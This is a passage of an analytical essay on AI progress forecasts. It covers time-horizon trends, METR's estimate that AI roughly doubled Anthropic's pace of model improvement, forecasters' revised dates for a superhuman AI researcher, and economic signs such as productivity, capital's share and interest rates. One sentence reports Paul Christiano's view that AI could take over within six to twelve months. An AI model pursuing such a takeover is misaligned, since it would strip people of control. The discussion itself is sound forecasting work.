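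OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports AI's success on real research tasks of different lengths.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these two groups, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises much less, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures are far below both typical lengths. Still, the result suggests that people can look at the same company and disagree because AI became much more likely to complete long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

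The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who trust AI more will probably give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. In October, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so a different mix could move the average considerably even if AI's abilities stayed the same.

### How earlier extrapolations have done

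*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check. Commenters in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, an August discussion thread, compared them with GPT-5. The scenario's accelerating curve required an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score then was about 75%.

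One commenter took GPT-5's horizon as strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model that year would reach eight times that horizon, and none did. But by Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve had implied. The authors also raised their estimate of the overall pace of events, from about 65% of the scenario's pace in April 2026 to 70–90% in August. At 80%, a milestone that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after two and a half.

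This is a respectable result for a forecast that many people considered absurd, though the forecasters graded it themselves. The later parts of the scenario, where AI research accelerates sharply, are much harder to predict than the first 16 months.

By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That makes the expert median a poor default for forecasting test results. These results don't by themselves discredit the same experts' much later dates for human-level AI, because AI can improve faster on tests than at useful work.

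Extrapolating an exponential trend can underestimate AI progress, even when done carefully. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete without first writing out their reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT). This time horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019 and reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, the paper's median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026.

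That is about three years of progress at the old rate in five months. The estimate is rough because Astra passed nearly all of the tests, but even the bottom of the full range, eight minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. The researchers had seven years of data and a plausible curve, yet a single new model made their forecast obsolete. A jump of the kind AI Impacts studied would do the same, though this one is far below its threshold of ten years' progress.

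Some much older forecasts extrapolated computing power until it matched the human brain. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good compared with what most people expected at the time. It is too early to judge most of these dates, but Moravec's first was wrong.

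### What happens if spending stops growing so fast

Every trend in this debate comes from a period when AI companies were multiplying their computing power. A forecaster who extrapolates the time-horizon trend by calendar date assumes that this growth will continue, or that something else will make up for a slowdown.

Growth this fast can't continue for long without a transformed economy. If revenue has to pay for the chips, the AI Futures Project's figures imply revenue of $82 billion in the first year, $336 billion in the second, $1.4 trillion in the third and $5.7 trillion in the fourth, which is nearly a fifth of the US economy. Investors can pay in advance, but only while they expect the revenue to arrive. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, and the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that inputs will soon grow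 more slowly.

The effect on the time horizon could be large. Suppose, as an extreme case, that progress depended only on computing power, and that each doubling of the horizon required the same percentage increase in it. OpenAI's spending grew 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. If growth in computing power slowed from that rate to 1.5-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to almost a year. The horizon would then take about five and a half years to grow from 40 hours to 2,000, instead of 20 months.

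Progress may also slow because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly, and it accounts for much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could expand it much faster than the total. Raising its share from 1% to 50% allows a 50-fold increase. After that, devoting all computing power to it would only double it, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. If this rapid expansion caused the trend to speed up in 2024, the faster trend was partly a one-time gain.

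According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This supports the view that progress tracks spending, though their analysis does not establish how much AI itself contributed.

The slowdown hadn't appeared in the time horizon by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was still under four months. A software intelligence explosion could also make up for slower growth in chips. The AI Futures Project now extrapolates the horizon against effective compute, which at least separates these possibilities. A forecaster can then expect steady progress per doubling of effective compute and still predict slower progress over time, if neither budgets nor software efficiency grows fast enough to maintain the present pace.

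## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Better software can make up for slower growth in chips only if something speeds up software research, and the obvious candidate is AI. AI companies publish many figures on how much AI already helps, but these differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things. Some measure the share of the work that AI does, and others measure how much it speeds up a task or a person's whole job. Forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up overall progress, which is the hardest to measure.

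The table combines figures from Anthropic and OpenAI with two from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. These figures appear in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, in Tom's Hardware and in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

| What it measures | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code written by its AI, Claude | November 2026 | over 90% |
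| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% |
| AI workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research | November 2026 | 5.7 |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Productivity with AI, as Anthropic's staff estimate it | October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Anthropic's pace of progress, compared with before October 2025 | October 2026 | 1.9 times |

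### From code to overall progress

Suppose writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, and AI writes 90% of the code instantly. The remaining work still takes 73% of the original time, so research goes at most 1.37 times as fast. Checking the AI's code would reduce the gain further.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the increase still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. A simple Cobb-Douglas calculation gives a similar answer. If coding made up a third of the work, eight times as much code would make a researcher twice (8^(1/3)) as productive.

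A commenter on Kwa's post points out that if researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half their time, useful code could at most double, however fast AI wrote it. An eightfold increase then means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it is worth little. In another commenter's experience, people can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often, which supports the second explanation.

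*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a researcher's speed-up more clearly. AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up all AI help in exchange for every employee doing four hours' work in each hour. This faster pace would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level with its Mythos model.

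Even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by much less, because researchers need chips for experiments and some progress comes from buying more chips. In Forethought's simple model, doubling researchers' speed makes software progress about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress becomes only about 1.2 times as fast. AI could therefore write nearly all of a company's code and double its researchers' productivity while speeding up progress by only about a fifth.

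### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff gave the 12-fold estimate in informal Slack polls. It was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

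People's answers also depend on the question. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said AI made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Both can be true if they use some of the extra speed for work that wasn't worth doing before. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

Experiments have found smaller effects. In early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a later study, but couldn't rule out that AI had no effect. These results are a good reason to distrust self-reports, but because both studies predate the models that Anthropic's staff used in October 2026, they are a poor basis for estimating the current speed-up at an AI company.

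### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids some of these problems by measuring how quickly Anthropic's models improve. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR's summary in thezvi, the staff also saw test scores for unreleased models, computing power by type of training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and measures of software efficiency.

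The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the evidence comes from three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and hadn't released. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up had been rising as it added newer models. It reported at least 1.5 times with Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5.

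The result depends on how METR analyses the data, and other reasonable choices give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4 times. One explanation is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to standard tests than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration may be an error in the baseline.

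METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually low. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that AI is automating still more of the research.

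In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also says Anthropic will publish its own analysis within weeks.

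METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than it should. The team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't biased towards finding one. But outsiders can't test its most important conclusion, which is about what caused the acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the training compute behind the models didn't start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps by assisting researchers and makes few important contributions on its own.

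Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the AI Futures Project, estimate from METR's findings that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI caused 80% of it:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The table repeats this for other values.

| Speed-up from all causes | If AI caused half the increase | If AI caused 80% |
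|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (would not surprise METR) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 3 (would not surprise METR) | 2 | 2.6 |

The lower values would hardly be a surprise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Lifland and colleagues stress that a speed-up of 1.7 is very different from making employees 1.7 times as productive. In Forethought's simple model, it would require software progress to be 2.4 times as fast, which in turn requires researchers to be almost six times as productive. That is half the gain that Anthropic's staff report, but more than the fourfold gain that Redwood Research had thought very unlikely a few months earlier. Either the gains grew quickly over the summer and autumn, or something in the calculation is wrong. For example, Forethought's model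 may understate how much researchers contribute, or METR may attribute too much of the acceleration to AI.

### Whether the companies' own figures disagree

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This is consistent with METR's finding of a doubled pace, because METR compared the present with an earlier period and included every cause of the speedup, while Anthropic's statement covers only AI's contribution. AI Futures puts that contribution at a factor of 1.7, also below two.

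The baselines also differ. Researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with that period leaves out part of AI's total contribution. A comparison with the past also understates AI's contribution if progress would have slowed without AI because ideas were getting harder to find.

METR still thinks the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, so "less than two" was accurate but less informative than "about two". Anthropic was less confident in its claim than before because its best tests had become too easy to measure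 further improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

This distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The company said it might soon reach that threshold, while Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has.

The automation index measures the share of research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work is at or above the next level down, where AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. If Claude did the 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up if Claude does 90%, so later steps in automation matter far more than early ones. Pistillo and colleagues make this argument about human bottlenecks and cite Anthropic's finding that Claude's sessions spend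 about 80% of their time waiting for people.

OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI running time per human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November. Li and colleagues point out that such figures don't measure effective research labour. An AI agent that spends a day on a failed experiment counts as much as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI also says that more computing power and the need for human direction complicate its results.

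On Naam's more sceptical reading of OpenAI's data, the 80% time horizon on real research tasks has risen only slowly, which is compatible with METR's result. An assistant that succeeds half the time can help a researcher a great deal if its failures are easy to spot. But people have to check the work, so AI can't yet run much of the research alone. The data Naam uses also come from a different company than Anthropic's index and cover messier tasks.

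His point about spending is harder to reconcile with METR's. He cites Imas and Garicano's finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR rules out faster growth only in training compute, but Anthropic also pays for experiments and for about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time. More agents raise both AI's contribution and the company's spending, so the two explanations overlap. The distinction matters because there is a limit to how fast a company can keep increasing its spending, and a software loop wouldn't need those increases.

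### Whether the loop could sustain itself

If AI doubled the pace of progress once and then stopped getting better at research, progress would continue at the faster pace but stop accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and others, models when feedback from AI to research would be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

Jones's idea production function gives a simple version of the condition. When software quality doubles, the next improvement becomes harder to find. To keep the pace from falling, effective research effort has to rise by a factor of at least

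2^(1/r)

where r is the returns to research effort. With Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39, the factor is 1.65. If AI did all the research, each doubling of software quality would double research effort, which is more than enough. While people still do part of the work, the increase is smaller.

Kokotajlo estimated in August that engineers work twice as fast with AI and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. At that rate, they would be three times as fast after five months. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, one doubling would increase their speed roughly 1.44-fold, short of the required 1.65. On the same assumptions, the loop would pass the threshold around the middle of 2027, or in early 2028 if r is 1.2.

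This calculation probably overstates the loop's strength, because some of the growing speed-up comes from more chips and because engineering is only part of research. Still, its result is consistent with the judgement of Chan and colleagues that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They say a better estimate would require data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

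METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data.

### How forecasters responded in November

The AI Futures Project's forecasters now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without it. Previously, Eli Lifland's median was around 2030, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

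METR's report was the largest single reason the forecasters changed their dates. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. They estimate that this speed-up puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They used several methods to work out the new dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
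|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

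The first method is the most persuasive because it doesn't require any further acceleration. The last gives the earliest date partly because it takes 1.7 as the current speed-up, although METR's range includes much lower values. It gives a later date when runs must also have a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the runs that remain usually have slower growth. When a model gives an outcome a 4% chance and a noisy measurement then suggests that it happened, forecasters should doubt both the model and the measurement. Lifland and colleagues mostly revise the model, and they warn that their quickly written post may contain errors.

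Paul Christiano has also become more alarmed. According to thezvi, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that AI was on pace for very rapid progress and could take over within six to twelve months. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output that he had expected to come first.

thezvi thinks the shift towards earlier dates is right but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

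Before METR's report, the writer Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later data resolve much of this concern, at least for Anthropic. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Naam's objection still stands, because faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that AI can take over the vaguer parts of research.

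The AI Futures forecasters assume in their dates that nobody will deliberately slow AI development by much. They and Christiano want companies to pause, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower progress. If companies or governments act on these calls, a Superhuman AI Researcher might not appear in 2027 even if the forecasters are right about how fast the technology could move.

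## What output, productivity and interest rates show

AI companies could improve their models twice as fast without changing the rest of the economy. But explosive growth must by definition appear in output, and most theories predict earlier signs in productivity, interest rates and the division of income between workers and owners. Some of these signs are present in 2026, but the clearest began before AI systems could do much useful work.

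### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

A good list of signs comes from Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, published the final version in 2021. In his model, the economy combines labour, which hardly grows, with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. Under competition, the two divide income so that

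capital's share / labour's share is proportional to (A·K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

K is the amount of capital, A is how productive each unit of it is, L is the amount of labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is above one, capital's share of income keeps rising as capital improves.

Nordhaus simulates an economy in which A grows by 10% a year and σ is 1.25, so the exponent is 0.2. A tenfold rise in effective capital per worker then raises capital's share of income only from 40% to about 51%. But as that share rises, capital's rapid improvement adds more to growth, and the economy can use the extra output to buy more capital. After about 70 years, growth is too fast to show on his chart. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, although workers receive almost none of total income.

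Nordhaus uses "singularity" for the point where growth passes 20% a year, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The table gives his six tests, with US data up to about 2015.

| Sign to look for | Why it should appear | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ above one | Otherwise capital's share can't keep rising | Ambiguous: σ is close to one |
| Productivity growth rises | Fast-improving capital counts for more of the economy | No: growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
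| Capital's share of income rises | Follows from the formula above | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Information capital accumulates and improves | No: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It improves faster than other capital | Yes, but it is over a century from dominating |
| Productivity rises outside information technology | Unmeasured improvements in computers would show up in the industries that use them | No |

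Growth in the simulation passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%. Capital's actual share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. In his model the share rises faster as capital accumulates, so a linear projection probably gives too late a date.

He also looked for acceleration on the demand side. If people spent a growing share of their income on the goods that were improving fastest, average growth would rise. In data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929, spending instead shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

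Nordhaus's tests are reasonable for his model, but explosive growth could happen in other ways without passing them. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, a singularity occurs with σ well below one because machines keep learning new tasks. A contributor to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, objects that he relies on fairly few years of data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. The most serious limitation is that national statistics might not change until a software intelligence explosion was nearly over, because it would begin inside a few companies and, in Chan and colleagues' example, could take less than two years.

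### Repeating the tests with later data

Capital's share has kept rising. Labour received 53.0% of output in the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). On Nordhaus's broad definition, the remaining 47% is capital's share. At his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096, close to the date he projected from data more than a decade older.

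The most systematic update of Nordhaus's tests is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators. It keeps three of his tests, on productivity, capital's share and information capital. It drops the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could rise or fall. In Davidson's fully automated economy, output is technology times capital (Y = A·K), so the ratio is 1/A and falls as technology improves. The falling ratio that Nordhaus counted against a singularity might therefore be a sign of one.

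In July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed strong evidence. The Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was neutral.

For each indicator, the Lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. It rates the evidence as strong if the actual figure is above 95% of the simulated ones, and as mild if it is above 80%. An indicator can therefore be rated strong just by continuing an old trend, as both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, do. The method can show whether the economy is moving in the predicted direction, but not whether AI has changed the speed.

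One of the neutral indicators is closer to the mechanism Davidson describes. The Lab traces a dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain to find what share eventually pays for capital instead of labour. If machines could build more machines without people, the share would be 100%. It has been flat or falling slightly, so these data show no sign that electronics production is becoming self-sufficient.

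### Kurzweil's forecast of faster growth

Ray Kurzweil made a fairly specific forecast of accelerating growth in January 2001, in an early version of his essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", which the think tank FAI quotes in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). US policymakers at the time treated 3.5% a year as the fastest growth that wouldn't cause inflation. Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would let the economy exceed this limit safely. He also expected recessions to be short and shallow, and long-term growth to continue at a "double exponential rate".

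Between 2002 and 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the Great Depression occurred between those two years. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints of the essay, and FAI knows of no numerical growth forecast from him after 2005.

The failure of Kurzweil's forecast is good evidence against the belief that cheaper computing soon makes the whole economy grow faster. Computers did improve enormously over those years, so his mistake was inferring faster output growth from better technology. Forecasters who predict economic growth directly from AI test results make a similar inference.

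It is much weaker evidence against Davidson's forecast, because that forecast requires machines that can replace workers in nearly all jobs, and no such machines existed between 2002 and 2024. Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI don't depend on his growth forecast, so they could still be roughly right.

### Growth, productivity and investment in 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But quarterly figures are erratic. Growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. World output has continued to grow by roughly 3% a year.

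FAI estimated how fast growth would have to be to count as a break from the trend. It fitted a simple textbook model to quarterly US growth from late 2020 to 2025 and calculated the range that should contain growth in 99% of future quarters. A quarter with 10% growth would fall well outside this range, but a quarter with 5% growth would not. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years, so his forecast would be easy to confirm. An OpenAI employee known as Roon expects growth above 5% in 2027, which could happen without a break from the trend. Several years in a row of 5% growth would be stronger evidence of a break than one quarter.

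Productivity, measured as output per hour, rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, which leaves it almost 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But the period of faster growth begins three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of the improvement. Productivity also grew faster than this during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

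Brynjolfsson interprets the figures more optimistically. He estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double its average over the previous decade, because job gains for the year were revised down from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing at a healthy rate (Fortune, 2026). Growth has slowed since then, which doesn't disprove his interpretation but doesn't suggest a continuing acceleration. The Stanford tracker, produced by the laboratory he directs, still rated productivity growth as neutral in July.

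AI investment has changed far more than productivity. The five largest cloud computing companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises estimates that put the total at $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, equal to about 19% of private fixed investment in the United States. The increase in 2026 equals more than 1% of the American economy. Some of this spending happens abroad or goes on imported equipment and doesn't add to US output, but the rest raises growth even if the data centres never make anyone more productive. A year of fast growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do.

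AI companies' revenue would be around $80 billion a year on the AI Futures Project's extrapolation, or less than 0.3% of the US economy. Revenue on this scale could double several times without a visible effect on national growth.

One recent survey found that the share of people using AI at work had fallen, while Gallup and another research team found that it was still rising towards 50%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*. American firms lead in adoption but expect to increase their use only slightly, while firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect larger increases. These figures are weak evidence of how much work AI does, because a company that has bought a few chatbot subscriptions may count as an adopter.

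### More code and slightly more software

Software should be one of the first industries where AI raises output, because programmers adopted it early and use it heavily. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026.

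Developers who adopt AI may have been about to become more active anyway, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would be misleading. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They found no difference in trend between the groups before adoption, and they checked the method by applying it to coding tools that don't use AI.

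The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
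| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but finished releases rose only 30%. People still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

Even the 30% may overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps hasn't. A larger share of new apps now attract almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

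This is the best evidence so far that a huge gain on one task can become a small gain in output. It has important gaps, because it leaves out software that companies write for their own use and measures quality only indirectly. The effect on releases has also grown with each generation of tools, from 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with later tools included, so it may rise further.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

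National statistics describe the past, but interest rates depend partly on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to infer when investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. In standard theory, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

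impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure that consumption would grow by 30% a year, it would be 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add another five points.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that the argument even covers assets with no connection to AI, such as US government bonds. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or financial markets are badly underestimating it. Someone confident that markets are wrong could profit by borrowing cheaply now.

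Rates respond much less when investors are uncertain. Suppose there is a probability p that explosive growth or extinction comes before a bond matures. The bond's payment may be almost worthless to its owner in that case, but it is as valuable as ever in the others. The bond therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − p of its normal price. For a bond that matures in T years, the yearly interest rate rises by at most

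−ln(1 − p) / T

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Largest rise in the 10-year rate, in percentage points | Largest rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

A 50% chance of explosive growth within 30 years would thus raise the 30-year interest rate by at most 2.3 percentage points, however fast the growth. That is a noticeable change, but other factors can move rates as much. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't certain of explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence that they think it unlikely.

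Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reach a compatible result by calculating how much growth AI companies must expect for their investment to make sense. By their calculation, expected long-term growth rises from 2% to about 7% a year, with a large risk that the boom never comes. Yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because safe bonds are valuable to investors if the boom fails. The extra return investors demand on shares rises by about three percentage points.

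Their calculation reconciles enormous AI investment with ordinary interest rates, but it assumes that companies invest for sensible reasons and can adjust without friction. Companies that feared losing their market to a rival might spend just as much while expecting far less growth.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that the effect on interest rates depends on what growth consists of. If AI mostly produced more of today's goods, people would value an extra future dollar less. If it produced treatments that no amount of money can buy now, they might want to save more to afford them, and interest rates could fall. The extinction part of the argument has a similar weakness, since people who think disaster is probable may still save for the case in which they survive.

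Real interest rates have risen. The Stanford tracker, which uses ten-year inflation-protected government bonds, raised its rating from neutral to mild between June and July 2026. It describes rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. The rise has ordinary explanations. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate in September for the first time in three years. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that inflation was 3.6% that month and that war with Iran had pushed up energy prices. AI companies' demand for capital may also raise rates, even if lenders expect nothing unusual to come of it.

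### What measured output can miss

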